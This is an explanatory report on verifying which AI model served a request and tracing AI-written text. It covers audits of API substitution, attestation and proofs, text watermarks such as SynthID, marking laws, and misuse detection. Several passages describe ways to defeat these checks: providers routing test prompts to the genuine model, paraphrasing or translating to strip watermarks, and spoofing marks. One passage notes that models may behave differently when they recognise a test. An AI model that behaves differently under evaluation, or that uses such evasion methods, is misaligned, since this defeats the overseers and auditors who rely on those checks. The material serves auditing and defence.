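Later that year, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first, this affected 0.8 per cent of requests for that model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to reach the same server as the first, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

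The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally made the model favour tokens that did not belong, so the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

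Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations still missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault was probably also hard to see because it affected so few requests. In early August, only about eight of 1,000 test prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, and even if all eight answers were bad, the score would have fallen by less than a percentage point.

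Privacy protections slowed this diagnosis. Engineers had only limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The company could have reduced this problem without giving them access to everyone's chats, for instance by logging which type of server handled each request. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build debugging tools that protect their privacy.

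Anthropic attributed all three faults to infrastructure. A check that compared only the model's weights with those of the tested version might therefore have passed throughout, even while users were getting Thai words in their answers.

### Comparing an API with a reference model

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare the provider's replies with those of a model they trust. If the model is open-weight, they can run their own copy for the comparison. For a closed model, they can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own API, or this month's replies with last month's.

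Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a formal statistical test. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the API and the reference model. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which the two texts match. Apart from scaling, the test statistic is

D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the API) − 2 × (average matches between them)

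Suppose two replies from the reference match at 20 positions on average, two replies from the API match at 24, and a reference reply and an API reply match at 17. Then D is 20 + 24 − (2 × 17) = 10. If both sets of replies came from the same system, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a D of 10, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D after each shuffle. The API fails at the 5 per cent level if fewer than one shuffle in 20 gives a value that high.

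In simulations with an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. The changes it was tested on included watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights by more than a completely different model's would have. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded the company. A failed test doesn't show whether the cause was deliberate fraud, an undisclosed saving or a badly applied setting.

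*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways a dishonest provider can evade such tests. It can send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test prompts and send those to the genuine one. If the auditor asks the model for its name, the provider can use a hidden instruction to make it give the expected answer. Cai and colleagues also trained software to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals. It was right about half the time, no better than chance, although the same kind of software had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy.

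There is evidence of substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services using fingerprinting, which compares replies to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own API but only about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs.

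Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows that an endpoint behaves differently but not why. Even a fingerprint that matches another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. A pass applies only to the period of the test, since the reseller could change models the next day.

Honest providers also make comparison difficult by choosing different temperatures, adding their own system prompts or penalising repetition, usually without documenting it. An auditor who treats every difference as fraud will wrongly accuse many of them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish the effects of these settings from the substitution of another model. The settings tend to make a provider's whole batch of replies more or less probable under the claimed model, while a substitute adds individual replies that are very improbable.

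The auditor runs the claimed model and uses it to score how unlikely each of the API's replies is, in standard deviations from the model's typical output. Software then picks the temperature at which these scores center on zero across the batch, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the replies that still score above 3. The API fails the test if it returns more of these replies than the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

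TokenRhythm tested API-TAIL on 26 endpoints that it considered honest, and the highest false alarm rate on any of them was 6.9 per cent. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, API-TAIL caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', never caught it in the main settings where TokenRhythm compared them. But in one setting API-TAIL also failed completely when 10 per cent of requests were substituted, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that setting was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer, which is a replacement that a provider might plausibly make.

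An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Auditors can therefore repeat a failed test with fresh prompts before accusing a provider. Requiring two failures reduces a false alarm rate of 6.9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, assuming that chance alone causes the errors.

API-TAIL has to run the claimed model, which requires its weights, so it can't check whether a closed service such as ChatGPT is using the advertised model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the reasoning summaries that some closed services return. For most closed models, though, outsiders can tell that replies have changed but have no independent copy of the model to compare them with.

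### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider can offer much stronger evidence than samples of text, for example by sharing the seed for each request. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check outputs. An auditor with the same model, settings and seed can recreate the random numbers and see which token should have been chosen.

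Tiny numerical differences between machines can change which token gets the highest total, so the auditor measures the size of each disagreement. If the provider's token has a total of 9.29 and the auditor's preferred token has 9.31, rounding could explain the difference. If the totals are 5.2 and 9.3, the provider probably ran a different model or used different settings. When providers followed the agreed settings, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect heavy quantisation almost perfectly. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and auditor used different chips, the method sometimes missed the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

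This costs the provider almost nothing, and the auditor can check a finished reply faster than the model wrote it because the computer processes all the reply's tokens at once. Providers can also use the method to find faults in their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, 1 per cent of the time, picked a token at random from the most likely ones, and their method detected it in one of the smaller models they tested. Anthropic's evaluations missed a similar fault.

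An exact match would be better still. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs down to the last digit, even on a different type of NVIDIA chip, without slowing the original system. This works only if the provider has kept the right information about the run and its software avoids certain operations. Rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced a reply.

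All these methods require the auditor to have the weights, which a company like OpenAI would give only to a very trusted outsider. Attestation doesn't require sharing them. After validating a version, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the software and weights. The processor in a secure enclave computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the processor's manufacturer installed. The user's device sends a fresh random number for the processor to include in the signed statement, so that the provider can't replay an old one. The device then checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

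If everything matches and the hardware is sound, the approved version handled the request. A match does not show that this version gives good answers. If the fingerprint covers the program but not the weights, a match also does not rule out a different model, because the same program can load one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown from this kind of check at about 20 per cent on NVIDIA's H100 chip. New hardware may cost more than the slowdown, since a provider that uses other chips might have to redesign its systems.

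A cryptographic proof needs no special chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that those weights produced a particular output. Generating the proof is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, proving a 300-token version of the bank email would take about nine days.

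Guo and colleagues reduce the cost by asking for proofs on only a few requests. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, and reveals afterwards which replies the provider must prove. Because exact results vary between machines, the provider proves how far its calculations were from an ideal version of the claimed model. If it cheats on a fraction α of requests, and each check of a cheated reply has a probability d of exposing it, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it is

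N = log(0.05) / log(1 − αd)

If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and each check of a cheated request has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. If the provider cheats on 1 per cent of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000. The prototype slowed the service by about 1 per cent. But the scheme assumes that the provider wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't recognise the auditor.

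| Method | What a pass supports | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | The API writes like the reference model | Usually under $1 per audit | Misses small or selective substitutions |
| Rerunning with the same seed | The provider used the claimed model and settings | Almost nothing for the provider | The auditor needs the weights |
| Attestation | Approved software handled this request | About 20 per cent slower, plus special hardware | Physical attacks on the hardware |
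| Proof of a whole reply | The committed weights produced this reply | Days for a short email | Too slow for ordinary use |
| Proofs on a random sample | The provider doesn't cheat on a large scale | About 1 per cent slower | Rare or targeted cheating |

A court that wants to know which model wrote the bank email needs attestation, a proof or a rerun for that request. A clean result from random checks would only show that the provider was generally running the model it claimed to run that month. That may be enough for a customer deciding whether to renew a contract.

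### When the tests themselves mislead

Even with proof that the released system is the one that was tested, someone still has to judge its answers. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers for their NIST report on monitoring. The practitioners they heard from complained about a lack of standards, agreed baselines and reliable answers to compare outputs with. One told a workshop, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people, but it mainly documents unsolved problems.

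Open-ended answers have no agreed measure of correctness. Two good doctors, for example, may disagree about the best reply to a worried patient. Providers often ask another model to grade the answers, which is cheap but adds a second system that can change or make mistakes. Suppose the grader is wrong about 5 per cent of refusals and 5 per cent of non-refusals. A real fall in the refusal rate from 98 to 96 per cent will then appear as a fall from 93.2 to 91.4 per cent, and the provider will need about 3,440 prompts per version to detect it, three times as many as with a perfect grader.

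The provider should use the same version of the automated grader in every test and have people check a sample of its verdicts. It can also replace vague questions with narrower ones. Graders will agree more often on whether a reply told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance than on whether it was helpful.

Test sets can also leak into training data, either because someone publishes the prompts or because a provider trains on the logs of customers who tested its API. A provider or customer can write a fresh set of equally difficult prompts every few months and run it alongside the old one. If a new version scores higher than earlier ones on the old prompts but not on the fresh ones, it may have been trained on the old prompts. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should check that earlier versions scored equally well on both sets.

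Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently in them, so fresh prompts alone won't solve the problem. Real requests, used with personal details removed and with users' permission where necessary, are less likely to be recognised as tests than a list of puzzles with neat answers. The provider can also compare the rate of bad replies in tests with the rate for similar live requests. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1 per cent of tests but 1 per cent of graded live conversations, the test score is a poor guide to the advice patients receive, either because the test is unrepresentative or because the model behaves differently when tested.

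### Changes that come faster than formal validation

Banks have long had a formal process for validating the models they use to estimate things like credit risk. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this process, a letter known as SR 11-7, with new guidance that the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that generative AI and AI agents are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance".

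The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They also planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In the meantime, a bank could validate a simple credit-scoring formula more formally than the chatbot that explains its loans to customers. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply.

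The regulators' point about speed is reasonable. If a full validation takes three months and the provider releases a new version every six weeks, each version will be replaced before the bank finishes validating it. Participants in the NIST workshops had the same problem with suppliers that kept adding features to tools already in use.

Providers can match the depth of the check to the size of the change. A new line in the system prompt might need only the automated tests and a staged release. A new model, a new tool or a new group of users should lead to a full review, and so should a series of small changes that together push a result below the minimum set at the last full review. The provider should decide which kinds of change need a full review before it makes any, so that it can't avoid one by classing a change as small afterwards.

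The bank can do part of this without the provider. It can write about 600 prompts based on its own customers' questions, save the approved version's replies, and run the prompts again whenever the version name changes. It can then compare the new replies with the saved ones prompt by prompt, without needing access to the old version, which the provider may already have retired. It should also run the prompts once a month when the name stays the same, in case the system has changed anyway.

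## Tracing an output back to the tool that made it

Unlike a bank that reruns its test prompts on a known service, a police officer who has only the teacher's email doesn't know whether the imaginary service, a competitor's service or a person wrote it. Until she finds out, she can't tell which provider to ask for logs. A newspaper with a suspicious photograph or a recording of a politician has the same problem.

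Four methods can help.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result supports | Why it may find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance metadata | A file that still carries the metadata | The named company signed this statement about this file | Someone took a screenshot or saved the file in another format |
| Watermark | A provider that marks its outputs, and access to its detector | The provider's tool probably produced at least part of the content | The text is short, or someone has rewritten it |
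| Search of stored outputs | A provider that kept the output and agrees to search | The service produced the same or a very similar output | The provider has deleted it |
| Trained detector | Only the content | The content resembles AI content that the detector has seen | The tool is new, or its writing is close to a person's |

A negative result from any of the four is weak evidence that a person wrote the email, because the officer would also get one if a model without a watermark generated it or the fraudster rephrased it.

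### Metadata that the provider signs

Provenance metadata is signed information in a file about how the file was made and edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo editors use it too. When the imaginary service generates a picture, it computes a fingerprint of the picture, writes a statement that the service generated the picture, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, and if they alter the statement, the signature check fails.

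Signed metadata is the hardest of the four kinds of evidence to forge, because doing so requires the provider's private key, but it is also the easiest to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file to another format, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. The company offers a free tool that checks files for Claude's credentials.

A valid signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. A fraudster could use their own certificate to sign a fake photograph as genuine, so the checking software also has to check whether the signer is trusted. A Claude credential shows only that Claude processed the file, and Claude may have just converted a real photograph to another format.

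Metadata would not help trace the bank email because plain text cannot store it, though a PDF of the same message could contain it.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark for text hides the signal in the choice of words. In one well-known method, the software does the following each time the model is about to write a word:

1. It combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, one of them favoured.
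2. It makes every favoured word slightly more likely.
3. It draws the next word from the adjusted probabilities and starts again with a new split.

Real systems do this with tokens. Suppose "confirm" and "verify" are equally likely after "please". If "confirm" is in the favoured half, the model will produce it more often. After "kindly", the tokens are split differently, and "verify" may be favoured instead. Readers don't notice, because both words are normal in both places.

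The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates each split and counts how many words came from the favoured half. In unmarked text, each word has an even chance, so 200 words will contain 100 favoured ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If the detector counts 130, the score is

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts reaches this score, so it is strong evidence that a single email is marked when the police already have reason to suspect it. But an email company that scanned 10 million unmarked emails at the same threshold would flag about 110 of them. If the scan also caught 50 marked emails, more than two thirds of the flagged emails would be unmarked.

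Longer watermarked texts are easier to detect because they give the detector more words to count. If the watermark raises the share of favoured words to 60 per cent, a text of 200 words has only about an 8 per cent chance of reaching 4.24, while one of 800 words has about a 93 per cent chance.

The watermark also works only where the model can choose between words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's *Principia* and can only continue with "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence that word. Code has the same problem, since a different word may break the program. In the bank email, the bank's name and address would carry almost no watermark signal.

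### SynthID's design and its trial on Gemini

Google uses a more elaborate method called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. SynthID-Text chooses each token with a knockout tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

The software turns the key and the last four tokens into a random seed, which it uses to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a three-round tournament. It then draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In each round, the software pairs up the remaining candidates and keeps the token in each pair with the higher score for that round, breaking ties at random. The winner of the third round becomes the next token in the reply.

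Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A tournament of that length would involve a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the result without drawing them. To check a text, the detector averages the scores of all its tokens across all the rounds, and this average should be higher for marked text. A text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores, and if it is unmarked, their average will fall between 0.487 and 0.513 about 95 per cent of the time.

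When each match has two competitors, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities. The scores are random, so over many seeds a token wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it. More competitors per match strengthen the signal but distort the probabilities and lower the quality of the text.

Google tested whether users would notice watermarking by sending a random share of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and comparing about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either. In a test on a smaller model, watermarking added 0.57 per cent to the time needed to generate each token.

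The user ratings are good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users, although most people never rate a reply. The detection results come from small open models that answered a set of questions, so they don't measure how often the detector works on real Gemini conversations. The watermark also makes a model's replies to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

Anthropic's announcement that it would watermark Claude's text revived the argument over whether watermarking harms quality. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press reports in which critics said that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who led the drafting of the EU's marking rules, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a length threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

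### What is left after editing

Editing removes the watermark signal from more words than the editor changes. If the split depends on the previous word, changing one word also makes the count unreliable for the next. Replacing one word in five at random therefore removes the signal at 36 per cent of positions. If the seed depends on the last four tokens, as in SynthID's experiments, the loss is 67 per cent.

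A strong watermark signal in a long text can survive editing. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted 15 per cent of the words in one test and inserted 15 per cent random tokens in another. In both tests, a marked SynthID text outscored an unmarked one more than 99.8 per cent of the time. *ByteMark* cautions that this does not guarantee a high detection rate at a strict threshold. Editing may lower a marked text's score from far above the threshold to just below it, even though the text still outscores nearly all human writing.

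Rewriting the text damages watermarks much more. *Watermark under Fire* compared ten text watermarks and found that their relative robustness depended more on their design than on the model or type of text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports that SynthID's detection rate in that comparison fell from 99.8 per cent on untouched text to 49.8 per cent after moderate paraphrasing. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the detection rates of all ten watermarks below 30 per cent.

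Tamim and Khan's own results are worse. They tested three watermarks: the favoured-word method, a variant of it that uses the same favoured half throughout, and an open-source version of SynthID. Before any editing, the detectors missed 70 to 83 per cent of marked texts. After paraphrasing, the first two watermarks disappeared every time and SynthID's did in 58 of 59 cases. The SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that had been paraphrased, a very high false positive rate for evidence in court.

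These figures probably overstate how weak companies' systems are. Tamim and Khan had only 30 marked texts per method, and the paraphrasing results come from repeated rewrites of the five to nine texts that each detector initially caught. Two of the three methods ran on a very small model, and the version of SynthID was not Google's. But their main complaint is hard to dismiss, because US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and neither of Anthropic's public explanations of its watermark includes one.

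Translation is a similar problem, because it replaces every word. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) translated marked English texts into Chinese and back, which made the watermark harder to detect, although longer texts kept more of the signal. *TTMark* (2026) spreads its signal over pairs of tokens and lets the detector search for the best alignment after an edit. This method raised SynthID's detection rate by 13.3 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent when a model rephrased 30 per cent of each passage, and by 12.3 points after translation there and back. A watermark is even harder to detect when a fraudster rewrites the whole email.

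Watermarks for images and sound make changes too small for people to notice. Compression alters the values of the pixels but doesn't move them, so a signal spread across the whole picture can survive. Cropping and rotation do move the pixels, so the detector has to work out where the signal should be before reading it. The EU's code on marking requires watermarks to withstand both kinds of change, as well as the re-recording of sound played aloud, but it sets no minimum detection rate. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than accidental damage. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo attacked several image watermarks without knowing their keys, and none was then detected more than 43 per cent of the time.

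People can also imitate a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this spoofing among the unsolved problems, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* points out that it could make a person's own writing look watermarked. A court that relied on the watermark alone could therefore blame the wrong company.

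### Searching the provider's own outputs

The provider can also search its log for text similar to the email the officer submits. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, compare this to the software universities use to find plagiarism.

A search can tolerate small edits that would defeat a fingerprint of the whole text. Suppose the email has 240 words and the provider compares every run of eight consecutive words. Changing one word affects at most eight of the 233 runs. If someone has rewritten the whole text, the provider can search for similar meaning instead. Knott and colleagues consider this more resistant to paraphrasing than a watermark. But a search by meaning for a polite letter from a bank would probably also find hundreds of similar ones.

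A match is more useful to the police than a watermark because it leads to a log entry with a time and an account. But the search works only on outputs the provider still has, so the imaginary service could find the bank email only until its safety copy expires on 8 February 2027.

The search tool creates its own privacy risk. If anyone could use it, an employer could paste in an employee's complaint to check whether a chatbot had helped write it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests an even more open version, in which search engines would index the outputs of free chatbots after software had removed personal information. It makes this part of its proposal optional and concedes that a reader might still work out who the user was from a series of replies. A safer design would accept searches only from verified bodies, such as the police, and record each search.

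### Detectors trained to recognise AI content

A trained detector learns from examples of human and AI content and needs no help from the provider. Anthropic's article on its watermark mentions some patterns that these detectors can pick up, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". Of the four methods, only this one can work on unmarked text from an open-weight model run on someone's own computer.

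Trained detectors are the least reliable way to trace an output. Dathathri and colleagues report that they do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often than other people's. Detectors also need regular retraining as models change. The experts who drafted the EU code did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

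Even a fairly accurate detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 99 essays, including nine written by students. If AI wrote only ten of the essays, the detector will flag about 19, more than half of them written by students.

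Identifying which tool wrote a text is harder still. Cai and colleagues trained software to tell models apart using many samples from each. But the officer has only one email, which the fraudster has edited, and it may come from a tool the software wasn't trained on.

### Naming the tool and naming the user

A watermark normally identifies a provider's key. If Claude's detector recognises the bank email, the officer learns that Claude was probably involved at some point, and she can take her questions to Anthropic. The company says that neither the watermark nor the key contains any information about the user, their organisation or the chat.

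The watermark doesn't show who the author was, either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release could carry an AI signature even if a person drafted it and Claude only tidied or translated it. The risk is small for proofreading, because a few corrected commas hold hardly any signal. But if a press officer writes in French and asks Claude for an English version, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries the full watermark.

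A provider could also build the user's identity into the mark, for example by giving each account its own key. The detector would then have to try every key, and with 10 million accounts, the threshold of 4.24 would produce about 110 false matches for a single unmarked email. To keep the chance of any false match at 1 per cent, the provider would have to require about 143 favoured words out of 200 instead of 130, and would miss many more of the emails that do carry a mark.

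Another way is to write a code number for the user into the text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a construction with two keys for each binary digit, one for 0 and one for 1. The software marks each block of text with the key for one digit of the user's number, and the detector tries all the keys to see which match. A number with 24 binary digits can distinguish 16.8 million accounts with 48 keys. But if each digit needed 200 tokens, the full number would take at least 4,800, about 16 times the length of the bank email. A single misread digit could also point to another real customer. If the detector read each digit correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it would get at least one wrong in about 2 per cent of texts. Extra digits can correct such errors but require more text.

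Even a watermark that is read perfectly identifies only an account, which someone may have stolen. The account holder may also have used the tool to write a harmless letter that a fraudster later copied. The watermark stays in every copy of the text, even after the provider deletes its logs. Anyone with the keys could link a whistleblower's anonymous letter to homework she wrote with the same tool, years after the provider had erased both conversations. A government could demand the keys for that purpose.

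A less intrusive approach is to have the mark identify only the tool and let the provider search its log after a justified request. This fails if the provider has deleted the log entry, but users can at least find out how long the provider keeps entries.

### The laws on marking

The EU, California and China all have laws that require marks.

| Law | Main duties of providers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
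| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | An amendment of October 2025 moved the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 |
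| China's labelling measures | Put a visible label on content that might mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata | 1 September 2025 |

If the imaginary service in the bank case was on the European market before August, the EU's extra four months meant it had no duty to mark the email it wrote on 10 November. The duty has applied to it since 2 December, and a company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

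The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how a provider can meet the duty. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities that its own method is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. Providers may choose to log outputs or store fingerprints of them as well, but these records do not replace the required marks.

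Providers must also offer a tool that detects their marks. The tool is free for most users. A service with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if its tool is expensive to run, but police, journalists and researchers never pay. On request, the tool must return a signed result with the time and a fingerprint of the submitted content, which would help a police officer prove later what she had checked.

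Because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts. Anthropic does this, and its detector is still in private preview. The teacher could therefore check a suspicious picture from her bank herself, but not the email. Anthropic has also added watermarks to many of its older models, but for six of them, changing some customer settings may make the watermark unreliable.

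At present, the officer may have to ask one provider after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance by automatically sending each query to the right detector or by adding a public signal that identifies it. Sending every text to every detector would produce more false matches. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged one unmarked text in 90,000, about one unmarked text in 4,500 would match at least one of them.

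California's law doesn't cover text, so it would not help with the email. The law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. The hidden disclosure it requires must name the provider and the system and include the time and a unique identifier, but the public detection tool may not reveal personal information about the user. Separate duties begin for large online platforms in January 2027 and for camera makers in January 2028.

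China's measures go further towards identifying the user. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a number for the content, and platforms must check files for this label. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the content. Together with China's identity checks, these measures give the police a direct way to trace a picture to a person.

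### A detector as a condition of release

Knott and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in 2023. A company would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its model's output before releasing the model to the public, and then let everyone use the detector for free. They argued that AI text would become so similar to human text that only the company that builds a model could make its output detectable. The law would let each company choose its method, which could be a watermark, a search of its log or something new.

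The EU has adopted part of this proposal. Dino Pedreschi, one of the proposal's co-authors, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's section for providers. Signatories to the code must test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market. But the Act requires reliability only "as far as this is technically feasible", and companies may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

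The most serious objection to the stricter rule is that people can evade detection. If a rewrite by another chatbot can remove most text watermarks, a regulator that insisted on reliable detection might have to keep every chatbot off the market. Knott and colleagues answer that a detector need only be reliable against the attacks that exist at the time, and that each company would have to prove this again for each new model. They leave the acceptable error rates to those who interpret the law. A lenient regulator could then approve a detector that misses most rewritten text, and the public might trust that detector too much.

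A company like Google can afford to provide a detector more easily than a start-up can. Knott and colleagues suggest that small companies could build on open-source detectors and that advertising or public funding could pay for the service. They point out that going without a reliable detector also burdens people, such as teachers who have to check whether AI wrote their students' work.

Knott and colleagues admit that the rule would be hard to enforce for open-source models, because users can remove the marking code. Since most such models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, they would require the original developers to comply and to make compliance a condition of their licences. That could cover many ordinary applications. State-sponsored groups would ignore the rule, and the paper leaves them to the police.

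## Finding misuse and linking it to an account

Watermarks and searches of stored outputs help only after someone has brought an email to the provider. The provider has to look for misuse in its own traffic to stop a fraud earlier or to find other emails by the same people. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators find cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They then work out what the user did and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it.

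The table shows how the imaginary service might do this, and what an auditor would need to see at each step.

| Step | In the bank case | Record for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Define prohibited uses | The policy forbids letters that falsely claim to come from a bank | The policy's wording on each date |
| Score traffic | A safety classifier scores every request | Score, limit and classifier version |
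| Group related activity | Software finds 40 similar letters from nine accounts | The rule that grouped them |
| Review | A person reads the letters and judges whether they are fraudulent | The decision, the reason and what the reviewer saw |
| Link accounts | Investigators compare payments, devices and behaviour | Each signal, and how many innocent accounts share it |
| Act | The provider warns, suspends or bans the user | The action, the notice to the user and any appeal |
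| Check for a return | Software looks for the same signals in new accounts | The time between the ban and the return |

A policy that forbids only "fraud" leaves each reviewer to decide what counts. A scammer might ask for a letter that appears to come from a bank, but so might the bank's own staff or a company that trains employees to recognise scams. The policy should specify what evidence would show that a request is legitimate, such as proof that the user works for the bank.

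### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of the imaginary service's 10 million requests on a given day are misuse. The classifier catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A second, independent review then upholds 95 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001 per cent |
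| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | About 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| Kept by the second review | 94 | 100 | 48 per cent |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless requests, but there are 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the provider banned a user for every flagged request, about 99 out of 100 bans would be mistakes. Even after the second review, slightly more than half of the remaining cases are harmless. If each case came from a different user and the provider banned all those users, it would wrongly ban about 36,500 people a year.

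If people do the second review at three minutes per request, it will take about 505 hours a day. With six hours of reviewing per shift, the provider needs 84 reviewers at work every day, or about 118 employees on five-day weeks. Investigating each of the 194 remaining cases for half an hour would take another 23 employees. A second model would be much cheaper than human reviewers, but models trained on similar examples tend to misread the same letters. If the second model failed to remove 30 per cent of the false alarms, investigators would have about 3,000 innocent cases a day instead of 100.

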